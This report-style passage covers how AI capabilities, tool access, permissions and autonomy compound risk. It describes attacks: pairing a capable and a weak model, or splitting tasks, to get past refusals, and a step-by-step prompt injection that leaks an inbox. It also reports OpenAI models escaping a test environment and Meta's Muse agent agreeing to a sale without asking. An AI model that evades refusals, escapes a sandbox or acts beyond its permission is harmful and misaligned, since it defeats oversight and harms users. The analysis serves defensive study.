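# Assessing the combined risk of AI capabilities and access permissions

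## What is being combined, and who controls each part?

The combined risk of an AI system comes from its features acting together: what the underlying model can do, which tools and data it can reach, how long it works without a person checking, who may use it, and whether anyone can download and modify it. Organisations usually approve these features one at a time, but together they can carry more risk than the sum of what each adds by itself. This excess is usually called compounding risk. Tracing it requires a separate term for each feature, because people who call an AI "powerful" in everyday speech combine several of them.

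In a hypothetical case, a software firm buys a coding assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and code. At first the assistant only answers questions in a chat window, and programmers copy out what they find useful. Then the firm adds a code runner so the assistant can run the code it writes. Next, the firm gives it internet access to read documentation and download software packages. The firm then adds credentials for the code repository and the cloud account, one of which also happens to give access to the customer database. Finally, the firm lets the assistant work through a task list overnight without supervision. Each step makes the assistant more useful, and a different manager could approve each one.

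### The model and its surroundings

A model is the trained program alone, so nothing the firm added is part of it. A system is the model plus whatever surrounds it in use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which joins a model (at first GPT-3.5) to a content filter. For agents, which are systems that plan and carry out steps by themselves, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), the tools, and the environment, which covers the product it runs in and the files and websites it can reach. The same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone, and the stakes differ too. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines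 the harness more broadly, to include all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, resumes work and produces effects outside itself.

**Capability** is what a model can do when it has good prompts, the right equipment and every incentive to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition in which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that definition, the firm's upgrades change how much of its capability the assistant can use, but not the capability itself. If the model can write a script that empties a database, it could already do so on the first day, in the chat window. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, describes capability as a ceiling,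 and how close a system gets to it depends partly on what its surroundings offer.

**Affordances** are the actions a model's surroundings make possible, such as running code, reaching the internet or spending money. The code runner and the internet connection are both affordances, and they count even if the model never uses them. A scoring guide in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) rates test scenarios from 1 (a purely advisory conversation) to 10 (broad and direct power to act), based only on what the scenario makes available. The firm's assistant starts near the bottom of such a scale and ends well up it, regardless of what it does overnight.

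Definitions of "capability" vary. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts running code and searching the internet as capabilities, and keeps "affordance" for the components and design of the system. By that definition, the code runner does add a capability. Different people usually change the model and its surroundings, and the narrower sense of "capability" lets anyone tracking combinations record those changes separately.

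An **access permission** authorises an AI system to use a tool, an account or a data source, or a person to use a model or one of its functions. A system can have an affordance without the matching permission, or a permission without the affordance. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a social media site: a system may be able to reach the site and read posts but not be authorised to publish, or it may be authorised to publish but have no connection to the site. The firm's credentials are permissions that also provide affordances, since each key makes new actions possible. A key can also make possible actions that the firm has not permitted. If the firm tells the assistant to leave the customer database alone but gives it a key that opens the database, only the model's tendency to follow instructions protects the customers.

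That tendency is called a **propensity**, as distinct from a capability, which is what the model can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes existing propensity tests for confusing the two when tasks vary in difficulty, and for often asking a model what it would do rather than putting it in a situation with consequences. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model may obediently help a malicious user, and may also break rules in an attempt to be helpful. Only the second is a fault of propensity in the sense of departing from what the model's operators intended, but either can do damage if the model has the affordances to do it.

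**Autonomy** is how long and how freely a system acts without a human approving its steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from capability, and grade it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background has more autonomy than one that has many tools but stops to ask. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which do not measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user. During the overnight shift, the firm's programmers become observers, although the tools stay the same.

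The harm from an unwatched mistake also depends on whether the action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, while the autonomy design determines whether a person must approve the action. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) class a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository as reversible, because earlier versions survive, and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. The software firm can undo a bad commit the next morning, but it cannot recall customer records that left its network overnight.

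A **safeguard** is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as refusal training, a classifier that catches misuse, an isolated machine or human approval. An upgrade can remove safeguards as well as add powers. The overnight shift, for example, gives the assistant more autonomy and drops the human approval used during the day. Internet access also weakens a safeguard, isolation, and it exposes the assistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an AI system to follow instructions by placing text in material it reads.

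**Open weights** are model parameters (the numbers that training produces) that anyone can download, run and modify. None of the firm's upgrades changes whether the model's weights are open, but this still matters because whoever holds the weights can alter the model's built-in refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

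| Stage of the coding assistant | What changes | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions only | Starting point: the model's capability and propensities, almost no affordances | Developer, then the firm as buyer |
| Code runner | Affordances | The firm, sometimes the user |
| Internet access | Affordances; weaker isolation | The firm and the hosting company |
| Company credentials | Access permissions, and the affordances they bring | The firm |
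| Overnight work | Autonomy; loss of step-by-step approval | The firm or the user |

The developer can replace the model with a more capable version, and every permission granted to the old model may then pass to the new one. The table omits this change because the firm does not make it.

### Who controls what

The developer trains the model, and so sets its capability, most of its propensities and its built-in refusals. It also decides whether to publish the weights. The hosting company, often a cloud provider, runs the model and controls the machines, network routes and logs. The deploying organisation, here the software firm, chooses the tools, writes the standing instructions and issues the credentials. The user sets the task and approves the steps, but may stop doing so. In Anthropic's applications, for instance, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval"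 or "block".

These roles overlap in practice. Many developers host their own models, and a firm that downloads an open-weight model can host it itself, which leaves the developer with no further control over how it is used.

Each party has only part of the information. The developer may see a request to run a script against a database but not that the database holds live customer records. The host sees computing time and network traffic and can only guess at their purpose. The firm's security staff know what each key gives access to, but they know the model mainly from what its developer publishes. The programmer who clicks "always allow" may not know that a colleague expanded the key's permissions last month.

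*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, nearly all of them built on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. They relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and ran no tests themselves, so a blank field may mean that a company ran a test but kept it private, though for a firm choosing an assistant this is little different from no test.

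*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure, since responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. This seems sensible and makes someone responsible for each part, but there may still be no one responsible for the combination.

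When one organization holds all the roles, it can see more of the combined risk, but not all of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment during the company's internal evaluation. They got out through what CSIS reports was a previously unknown vulnerability, an affordance that nobody had granted them.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into critical computer systems or producing a pathogen. A high score on a hard task is not enough to show this. CSIS asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has. They then identify which bottleneck the model removes and which obstacles remain. Comparing this with what people can already do using existing models and tools gives the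 marginal risk.

CSIS reports two biology results that show why a model's surroundings matter. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. Carrying out a protocol also takes materials and practical skill.

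The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines evaluations as assessments of "an AI model or system", so readers of any result need to know which was assessed. Even a score reported under a model's name partly reflects the setup used to test it. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, a University of Washington talk abstract, reports that seemingly trivial details of the harness, along with timeouts, unstable infrastructure and resource limits, materially change agents' benchmark results.

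If a model fails at a dangerous task in a model-level test, even though testers equipped it as well as anyone could, that is reassuring for every deployment of the model, at least until someone builds a better harness. A success is weak evidence about any particular deployment, where a filter or the lack of a tool may stop the model from doing the task. Failing the test also doesn't rule out harms that need no rare skill. The firm's assistant could wipe the customer database with commands that any junior programmer knows. There is no reason for a test for severe misuse to count knowing those commands as dangerous, because the danger comes from the assistant's access to the database.

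Developers attach thresholds to their tests, but Stix and colleagues observe that thresholds for individual capabilities do not usually account for how several capabilities compound. They found no consensus on how to do this.

### Flag, review, bright line

An organisation that does notice a worrying combination can respond in three ways.

A **flag** records or reports the combination without stopping it. For example, when someone attaches a database key to an assistant that already has internet access, the firm's software could log the combination and notify the security team while the assistant keeps working.

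**Case-by-case review** means judging one particular system and use before allowing it. In the ExxonMobil framework, reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which limits the levels of autonomy it can be given. They then weigh the possible impact, how reversible its actions are and who would be accountable. The central question is "Is the risk acceptable?" If the answer is still no at the lowest of the five levels, where a person invokes every action, the application needs a redesign. Reviewers using Zheng and colleagues' scheme might let the coding assistant carry out supervised, reversible steps during the day but not let it work overnight.

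A **bright line** is a fixed prohibition that applies whatever the merits of a particular case. Stix and colleagues give the example that nobody should deploy an AI system in direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the potential benefits and safeguards. A user's "block" setting can look similar, but the user can lift it later.

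## How can acceptable features add up to an unacceptable risk?

A claim that two features compound is a claim about four quantities. Let R stand for expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over some period. The interaction between features A and B is then:

R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

Suppose the software firm's managers are considering giving the coding assistant a database key (A) and letting it work unsupervised overnight (B). In this invented example, they expect to lose £1,000 a year with neither feature, £5,000 with the key alone, £3,000 with overnight work alone and £40,000 with both. Separately, the key adds £4,000 and overnight work adds £2,000, so managers who simply add these to the original £1,000 would expect to lose £7,000. The interaction is the other £33,000. The formula needs its last term because R(A) and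 R(B) both include the £1,000 that the firm would lose anyway, so subtracting both removes it twice instead of once.

A positive result means that the features compound each other's risk. Zero means that their risks only add, as they do when the features are unrelated. A negative result usually means that one feature offsets the other, the way hourly backups make a database key less dangerous. It can also mean that the features overlap, since a second key to a database that the assistant can already open adds almost no risk.

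Epidemiologists call this expression additive interaction and use it for pairs of exposures, such as two pollutants. *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg* mentions an argument that it is more useful than ratio-based measures for judging the public-health importance of an intervention. Epidemiologists often divide the result by the background risk to get a relative figure. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* explains that multiplying this figure by the background risk converts it back to absolute risk.

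*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the relative measure to larger groups of factors, but none of the factors can be protective, meaning that its presence lowers risk. Anyone applying the measure to AI systems would therefore record "no human approval" as the feature instead of "human approval". Larger groups matter because some dangers don't appear in any pair of features. For example, one agent vulnerability arises only when private data, untrusted input and outside contact are all present.

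### Chains and bottlenecks

Many serious harms require several steps, all of which must succeed. If there are four steps, each with an independent 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. An AI feature that raises one step's chance to 0.9 raises the overall chance to 0.1125, a gain of 0.05. Four such features, each helping with a different step, would each show a gain of 0.05 when assessed alone, for a total of 0.2. Together they raise the overall chance to 0.6561, a gain of 0.594, which is about three times the sum of the separate gains.

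| Steps raised to 0.9 | Overall chance | Gain from the latest feature | Overall chance with an unaided fifth step at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0625 | – | 0.000625 |
| One | 0.1125 | 0.050 | 0.001125 |
| Two | 0.2025 | 0.090 | 0.002025 |
| Three | 0.3645 | 0.162 | 0.003645 |
| Four | 0.6561 | 0.292 | 0.006561 |

The fourth feature adds nearly six times as much as the first, although it has the same effect on its own step. A reviewer who compares each new feature with the current system will notice this growth, but one who compares each with the original system will record an increase of 0.05 for all four.

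The additive scale is better than the ratio scale for deciding what to allow, because harm depends on the number of successful attempts, and 66 successes in a hundred attempts is a much bigger problem than 11. On a ratio scale, the features don't compound. Each one multiplies the overall chance by 1.8 whatever the others do, and four factors of 1.8 account for the whole 10.5-fold increase.

A fifth step that the features don't help with, such as getting hold of a rare material, might have a 0.01 chance of success. The four features would still multiply the overall chance by 10.5, but only from about one in 1,600 to one in 152, a gain of 0.006. This bottleneck suppresses nearly all of the risk, but it also makes the next feature far more important if that feature improves the fifth step. Raising that step's chance to 0.5 brings the overall chance to 0.031 if the other four steps are unaided,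 and to 0.328 if they have already improved.

Bottlenecks like this are why CSIS wants evaluators to ask which obstacles remain, and biology still has several. In August 2026, researchers reported using AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that were viable. CSIS notes that the work required experts, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice given the same models would lack the rest, but a well-equipped laboratory already has most of it, so the models could add much more to what the laboratory can do. The remaining obstacle is even clearer for nuclear weapons, since no model can supply enriched uranium. R therefore depends on who is using the system, and an interaction measured for a novice may be badly wrong for a state.

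The calculations so far assume that steps succeed or fail independently, but real steps often don't. Someone skilled enough for one step is more likely to manage the next, and a defender who notices an early step may block all the later ones. In the extreme case, any attempt that would succeed at the least likely step would also succeed at all the others, so the overall chance equals that of the least likely step. Four such steps at 0.5 give 0.5 overall, rather than the 0.0625 they would give if independent. Raising one of them to 0.9 doesn't change the overall chance, because the other three are still at 0.5, while raising all four gives 0.9. The joint gain is 0.4, down from 0.594 with independent steps, but assessing each change separately gives a gain of zero, so adding up the separate assessments misses the entire increase. However correlated the steps are, a chain that includes a step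 with a 0.01 chance can't have an overall chance above 0.01.

Some accidents don't follow a chain of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates linear pathways to harm from non-linear ones. For the non-linear ones, it draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in a complex, tightly connected system interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Multiplying step probabilities helps little with these accidents because nobody can list the steps in advance.

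### Lost safeguards and greater scale

One feature can also make another unsafe by removing a safeguard it depended on. For the coding assistant, the manager who approved the database key may have relied on programmers checking each command. If those programmers catch 19 out of every 20 destructive commands, dropping the check for the night shift makes the key 20 times as harmful for the same number of commands. Without the key, dropping the check may add little risk, so the manager who approves the night shift may see no problem.

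Removing a safeguard does no harm if the system can't do anything dangerous. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave 253 harmful office-computer tasks to a small open model that had been modified to remove its refusals. The model refused none of the tasks, but it did not complete any.

Scale and speed work differently because they change the number of attempts without changing each attempt. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that one goes wrong, times the damage when it does. Doubling either the number of attempts or the failure rate doubles the harm, and doubling both quadruples it. If the harm starts at 1, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. A firm that gives its assistant more work and a less reliable model in the same month will get this interaction even if neither change is related to security.

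Speed also leaves less time to stop an attack. If an intrusion takes a week, staff may notice it on the second day, but one that takes an hour may be over before anybody looks. Defenders can get faster too, which lowers the combined risk. According to CSIS, after the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

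### An experiment with individually safe models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early controlled demonstration of compounding risk in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observed that many malicious tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A capable model with good refusal training will do the hard part, and a weaker model with poor refusal training will do the easy part. Someone with access to both may be able to finish a task that neither model would finish alone, without tricking the capable model into breaking any of its rules.

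Jones and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as the capable language models and DALL-E 3 as the capable image model. The weaker models were five open language models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. For insecure code and explicit images, a person decided in advance how to split the task, with the capable model making something legitimate and the weaker one altering it. For hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, the weaker model proposed related but harmless tasks, the capable model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as worked examples.

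They also ran each model alone, once on the whole task and once on the same task split into parts. The split version matters because splitting a task might help even with only one model. The table gives the better single-model result wherever they ran both. Its last column applies the interaction formula to the success rates, assuming that a person with neither model would never succeed.

| Task and pair | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Pair | Excess over the sum |
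|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Insecure code: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Insecure code: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku | 25.3% | 3.0% | 24.3% | −4.0 |
| Explicit images, ordinary activities: Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 10.0 |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings: same pair | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 28.0 |
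| Explicit images, yoga poses: same pair | 12.0% | 1.0% | 54.0% | 41.0 |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% | 9.2 |
| Tweets aimed at one simulated user: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 68.0% | 0.0% | 71.7% | 3.7 |
| Tweets aimed at two simulated users: same pair | 25.3% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 8.4 |

The refusal rates support the explanation that a pair needs one model able to do the hard part and another willing to do the rest. On the insecure-code task, Opus and Sonnet refused every time, while the Mistral models almost never did. Llama 2 13B refused more than 80% of the time even when given a finished program to alter, and it succeeded only 4.0% of the time when paired with Opus.

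Opus scored zero on insecure code, so a developer testing it alone could reasonably have called it safe on that task. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in combination and keep testing after release, because a new model from another company can change what an old one makes possible. They accept that this gives no simple rule for what to withhold. A model that can do no more than write clear summaries of server logs could help an attacker, but it could help defenders at least as much.

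The largest gains are too big to attribute easily to measurement error, but the study has limits. GPT-4 judged the code and the tweets, while the researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking problems. The Twitter "users" were GPT-4 simulations based on accounts from a Russian disinformation operation, so the tweet results are very weak evidence about persuading real people. The researchers didn't try hard to break the capable models' refusals directly, and they acknowledge that a better direct attack might have beaten the combinations on some tasks. Expected harm also depends on more than the success rate, such as whether anyone deploys the insecure programs.

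### Later replications and defences

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, repeated the weak-and-strong pairing with newer models and 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly when asked directly, because it refused most. Pairing it with a weak open model that split up the questions raised the score to 45.3%, and training the weak model to split them better raised it to 50.6%. The weak model alone scored close to random guessing, so some of that 50.6% is luck, but most of the increase over GPT-5 alone seems real. Splitting made performance worse on questions that the strong model would answer directly, which suggests that the gain came from avoiding refusals rather than from extra computation.

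Brown and colleagues measure "uplift" as the attack's success rate minus that of the weak model alone. The interaction formula also subtracts the strong model's success rate when asked directly, which makes a large difference for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 82.0% in combination, but it answered 64.7% of the questions when asked directly, so most of that success didn't require the combination.

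Kothamasu and colleagues split harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts and gave them to a single agent, clearing its memory between parts. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of them completed at most 2.8% of the harmful tasks when given them whole, but between 42.7% and 68.3% when given them in parts. The risk came from combining the requests, with no second model involved. More capable models did not consistently complete more of the split tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute this to overthinking, based on reading the agents' records, but they ran the larger models only once.

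The obvious defence is to look at a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues had a detector keep each user's most suspicious past requests and judge them as a group. This raised the AUC of the larger of their two detectors from 0.71 to 0.86. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork.) The smaller detector improved only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. Many innocent requests in the same history still caused many more false alarms. For agents, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that monitors were good at separating split-up misuse from benign work but poor at locating the point where it became harmful.

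All of this helps only if someone can see the whole history. A company can't do much about requests spread over several accounts, and it can't see a weaker model running on someone else's computer. In the pairs of models that Jones and colleagues tested, the capable model's host would have seen only requests for legitimate work.

### How often do combinations compound?

A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that compounding is common. Ten features make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and it would be very surprising if most of them were dangerous. Two features interact only if both affect the same harm. A calculator and a spell-checker will probably never interact, however many other features the system has.

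The experiments can't show how common compounding is, because the researchers chose cases where it was likely. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 questions and kept about 1% of them, selecting for those that weak models got wrong and safe models refused. This is a sensible way to study the effect, but it leaves the questions where combining models has the most room to help. Kothamasu and colleagues likewise designed their tasks so that they could be split into harmless parts.

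Even so, the gains were uneven. Jones and colleagues tried all 15 pairings of their language models on insecure code. By the interaction formula, nine pairings beat the sum of their parts by at least eight percentage points, while the other six fell between −4 and +6. Mistral 7B and Mixtral succeeded about equally often alone, but a capable partner raised Mistral 7B's rate by 16 to 25 points and Mixtral's by 6 at most, so a model's solo results don't show how much it will gain from a partner. If open models become good enough to do most of these tasks by themselves, a second model will add less, but that wouldn't reduce the risk, because the attacker would need only one model.

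None of these studies surveyed ordinary feature pairs in deployed systems, so the share that compound remains unknown.

Claims that AI features "multiply" risk need the same caution. CSIS describes the Hugging Face incident as an early example of significant capabilities and loss of control "multiplying risk", but gives no figure. A figure can't be calculated from one incident, because it shows only what happened with both features present, and the other three terms of the formula remain unmeasured.

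A multiplier means little without the baseline and the assumptions behind it. In the chain example, the four features multiply the chance of harm by 10.5 with or without the fifth step, but the absolute increase is a hundred times smaller with it. The 10.5 also depends on the invented figure of 0.9. If the features raise the probability of each step only to 0.7, the multiplier drops to 3.8.

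## Why are private data, untrusted input and outside contact dangerous together?

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any email or web page as a single sequence, and it can't reliably identify which parts came from someone entitled to direct it. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking and so ignore it. In a jailbreak, the user tricks a model into producing something it should refuse, which mostly embarrasses the company that made the model. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and may only have asked for a summary of a web page.

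The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the model can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control) and a means of outside communication that could send the data out. He calls these capabilities, though all three come from the system around the model.

### How an email assistant leaks an inbox

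Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new messages, searches old ones for context and sends replies. An attack on it could go like this:

1. The attacker emails the user, hiding instructions in what looks like spam. This takes no password, since anyone can send an email.
2. Email-Bot reads the message while preparing a summary of the day's mail. This is the untrusted input.
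3. It follows the hidden instructions and gathers private messages from the inbox.
4. It emails them to the attacker.

Removing any one of the three features prevents the theft. If Email-Bot never reads strangers' messages, the attacker can't take control of it. If it has no private data, the attacker can take control of it but has nothing to steal. If it can't contact anyone, it can't send the private messages to the attacker.

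A reviewer who checked the features only in pairs would therefore find no risk of this theft. Two features can still cause other harms. For example, an Email-Bot that reads only trusted mail could send a private message to the wrong person.

Outside contact is the hardest of the three to recognise. An assistant can send data out without an email account, because a request for a web page or an image can carry information in its URL. A link can also send data out if the user clicks it.

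Researchers have found all three together in many products. Willison describes how GitHub's official connector for AI models combined them in a single tool. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code repositories and propose code changes that outsiders could see.

Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, covers two less obvious cases. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Although the user already owned the data, the emails could load images from outside websites, so opening one could pass file-download links to an attacker. At Salesforce, the untrusted text came in through a form for potential customers. Salesforce had limited which sites its AgentForce assistant could load images from, but one of the permitted domains had expired, and researchers registered it.

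Vendors promptly fixed almost all the failures that Willison had collected by June 2025, usually by blocking the channel that let private data out. They can't do this for a user who connects one company's email tool to another company's web tool, since neither company chose the combination.

Some vendors sell filters that claim to catch, say, 95% of injection attempts, but Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 50 versions has a 92% chance of at least one success. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker still has a 40% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one version will often block similar ones, but attackers can look for versions that differ in the features the filter relies on.

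### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed its rule in October 2025 as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **Untrusted input:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **Sensitive access:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **Outside effect:** it can change state or communicate externally.

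A new session starts with a fresh context window (the text the model is currently working from). If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta offers three ways to redesign Email-Bot, and gives another hypothetical agent for each arrangement.

| Property to restrict | Email-Bot | Another agent |
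|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads messages only from trusted senders | An internal coding agent that filters its data sources by author |
| Sensitive access | Works without real private data, for example in a test environment | A web research assistant in an isolated browser with no saved logins |
| Outside effect | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | A travel assistant that asks before it books or pays |

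Most of these designs restrict a property without removing it. The last version of Email-Bot, for instance, still sends email, and counts as having two properties only because its sending is limited. The count is therefore only as reliable as those limits. A list of trusted senders won't help much if an attacker takes over a friend's account, or if the friend forwards a stranger's message.

An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts by using the internet without access to anything sensitive, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens any internal systems. Anything it read online is still in its context and may contain an injection. If outside contact were restored after the agent had seen private data, the injection could make it send that data to the attacker, so contact has to stay off for the rest of the session.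 A new session removes this risk only if nothing the attacker wrote carries over in saved notes or files.

Meta's "outside effect" is wider than Willison's outside contact, because it covers changes of state, such as deleting a file, making a purchase or altering a live system, as well as communication that could carry stolen data. Suppose the software firm cuts its coding assistant off from the internet but leaves it with the database key and has it read bug reports from customers. The lethal trifecta no longer applies, because stolen records cannot leave, but the Rule of Two still does, because a malicious bug report could get the assistant to wipe the database. Meta's sensitive access is also wider than private data, since it includes systems that hold nothing worth stealing but whose failure would do serious damage.

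Even this wider rule leaves a gap. Meta's original diagram marked the pairing of untrusted input with outside effect as "safe", but Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent with those two properties can do harm without any private data. For example, Meta's own research assistant can fill in forms on arbitrary websites, so an injection might get it to post spam or place fake orders. Willison noted that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Like any rule that only counts features, it has the weakness of treating every pair alike.

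Meta says that following the rule avoids the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection, but that agents still need ordinary protections, such as having no more privileges than their work requires. The rule does not deal with spam, hallucinations or an agent's own mistakes. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

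### How well people approve actions

Blind confirmation would be a serious problem because Meta's scheme relies heavily on human approval. The scheme permits agents with all three properties only if they have human approval, and approval is also the reason the travel assistant counts as having only two.

Anthropic tested this kind of approval with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a specially built coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

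Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Growing habit is the obvious explanation, though people who got through that many prompts may have differed from the others.

These testers weren't risking their own code, and they may be more careful when they are. But the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, and a real attacker would try to make it look routine. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the study but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which might be sensible if nearly all the commands are harmless. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything without thought. Perhaps people review better when the questions are less frequent and concern the direction of the work, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

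If reviewers in ordinary use catch about 13.6% of destructive commands, they let about 86% through, so having them approve every action is a very weak basis for an exception to the Rule of Two.

### What "Always" allowed

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands. Either choice lets Claude Code take later actions that the user hasn't seen, in circumstances that may have changed.

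This happened to Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, in September 2026. He had let Muse, Meta's new consumer agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes Robb's screenshots, which show Muse arranging for a buyer to collect a keyboard listed at CA$15. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 pm and waited. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply that the seller was there, and at 9:38 he left. Robb learned about the arrangement only afterwards.

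Robb had given an "always allow" permission when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). SMARTmania's Czech report, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, adds that the permission covered automatic messages based on a template, and that Robb had put his pickup address in the template. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer.

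Muse's actions go through a separate control program, the Sentinel. SiliconANGLE explains that the Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user only if it can't find one. Robb's "always" presumably created such a policy. That would explain why the messages went out without a further prompt, but not why Muse agreed to the sale. NDTV Profit cautions that Robb's account and screenshots don't establish the cause.

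Meta found no breach of its privacy rules, according to SMARTmania, and Robb said the company had promised to explain the permission more clearly. Meta acknowledged a separate error, which the Los Angeles Times also reports. Muse had suggested to someone interested in another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set.

The case has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: messages from a stranger, a home address and the ability to reply. No attacker was involved; the buyer just asked where to collect a keyboard, as any buyer would. It was reasonable for Robb to allow routine messages and a stored pickup address, but together they caused trouble when the agent could also agree to a sale.

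Robb afterwards told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup. Muse said it would, but an instruction like this works only if the model follows it. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which removed its access to them.

### Letting software do the approving

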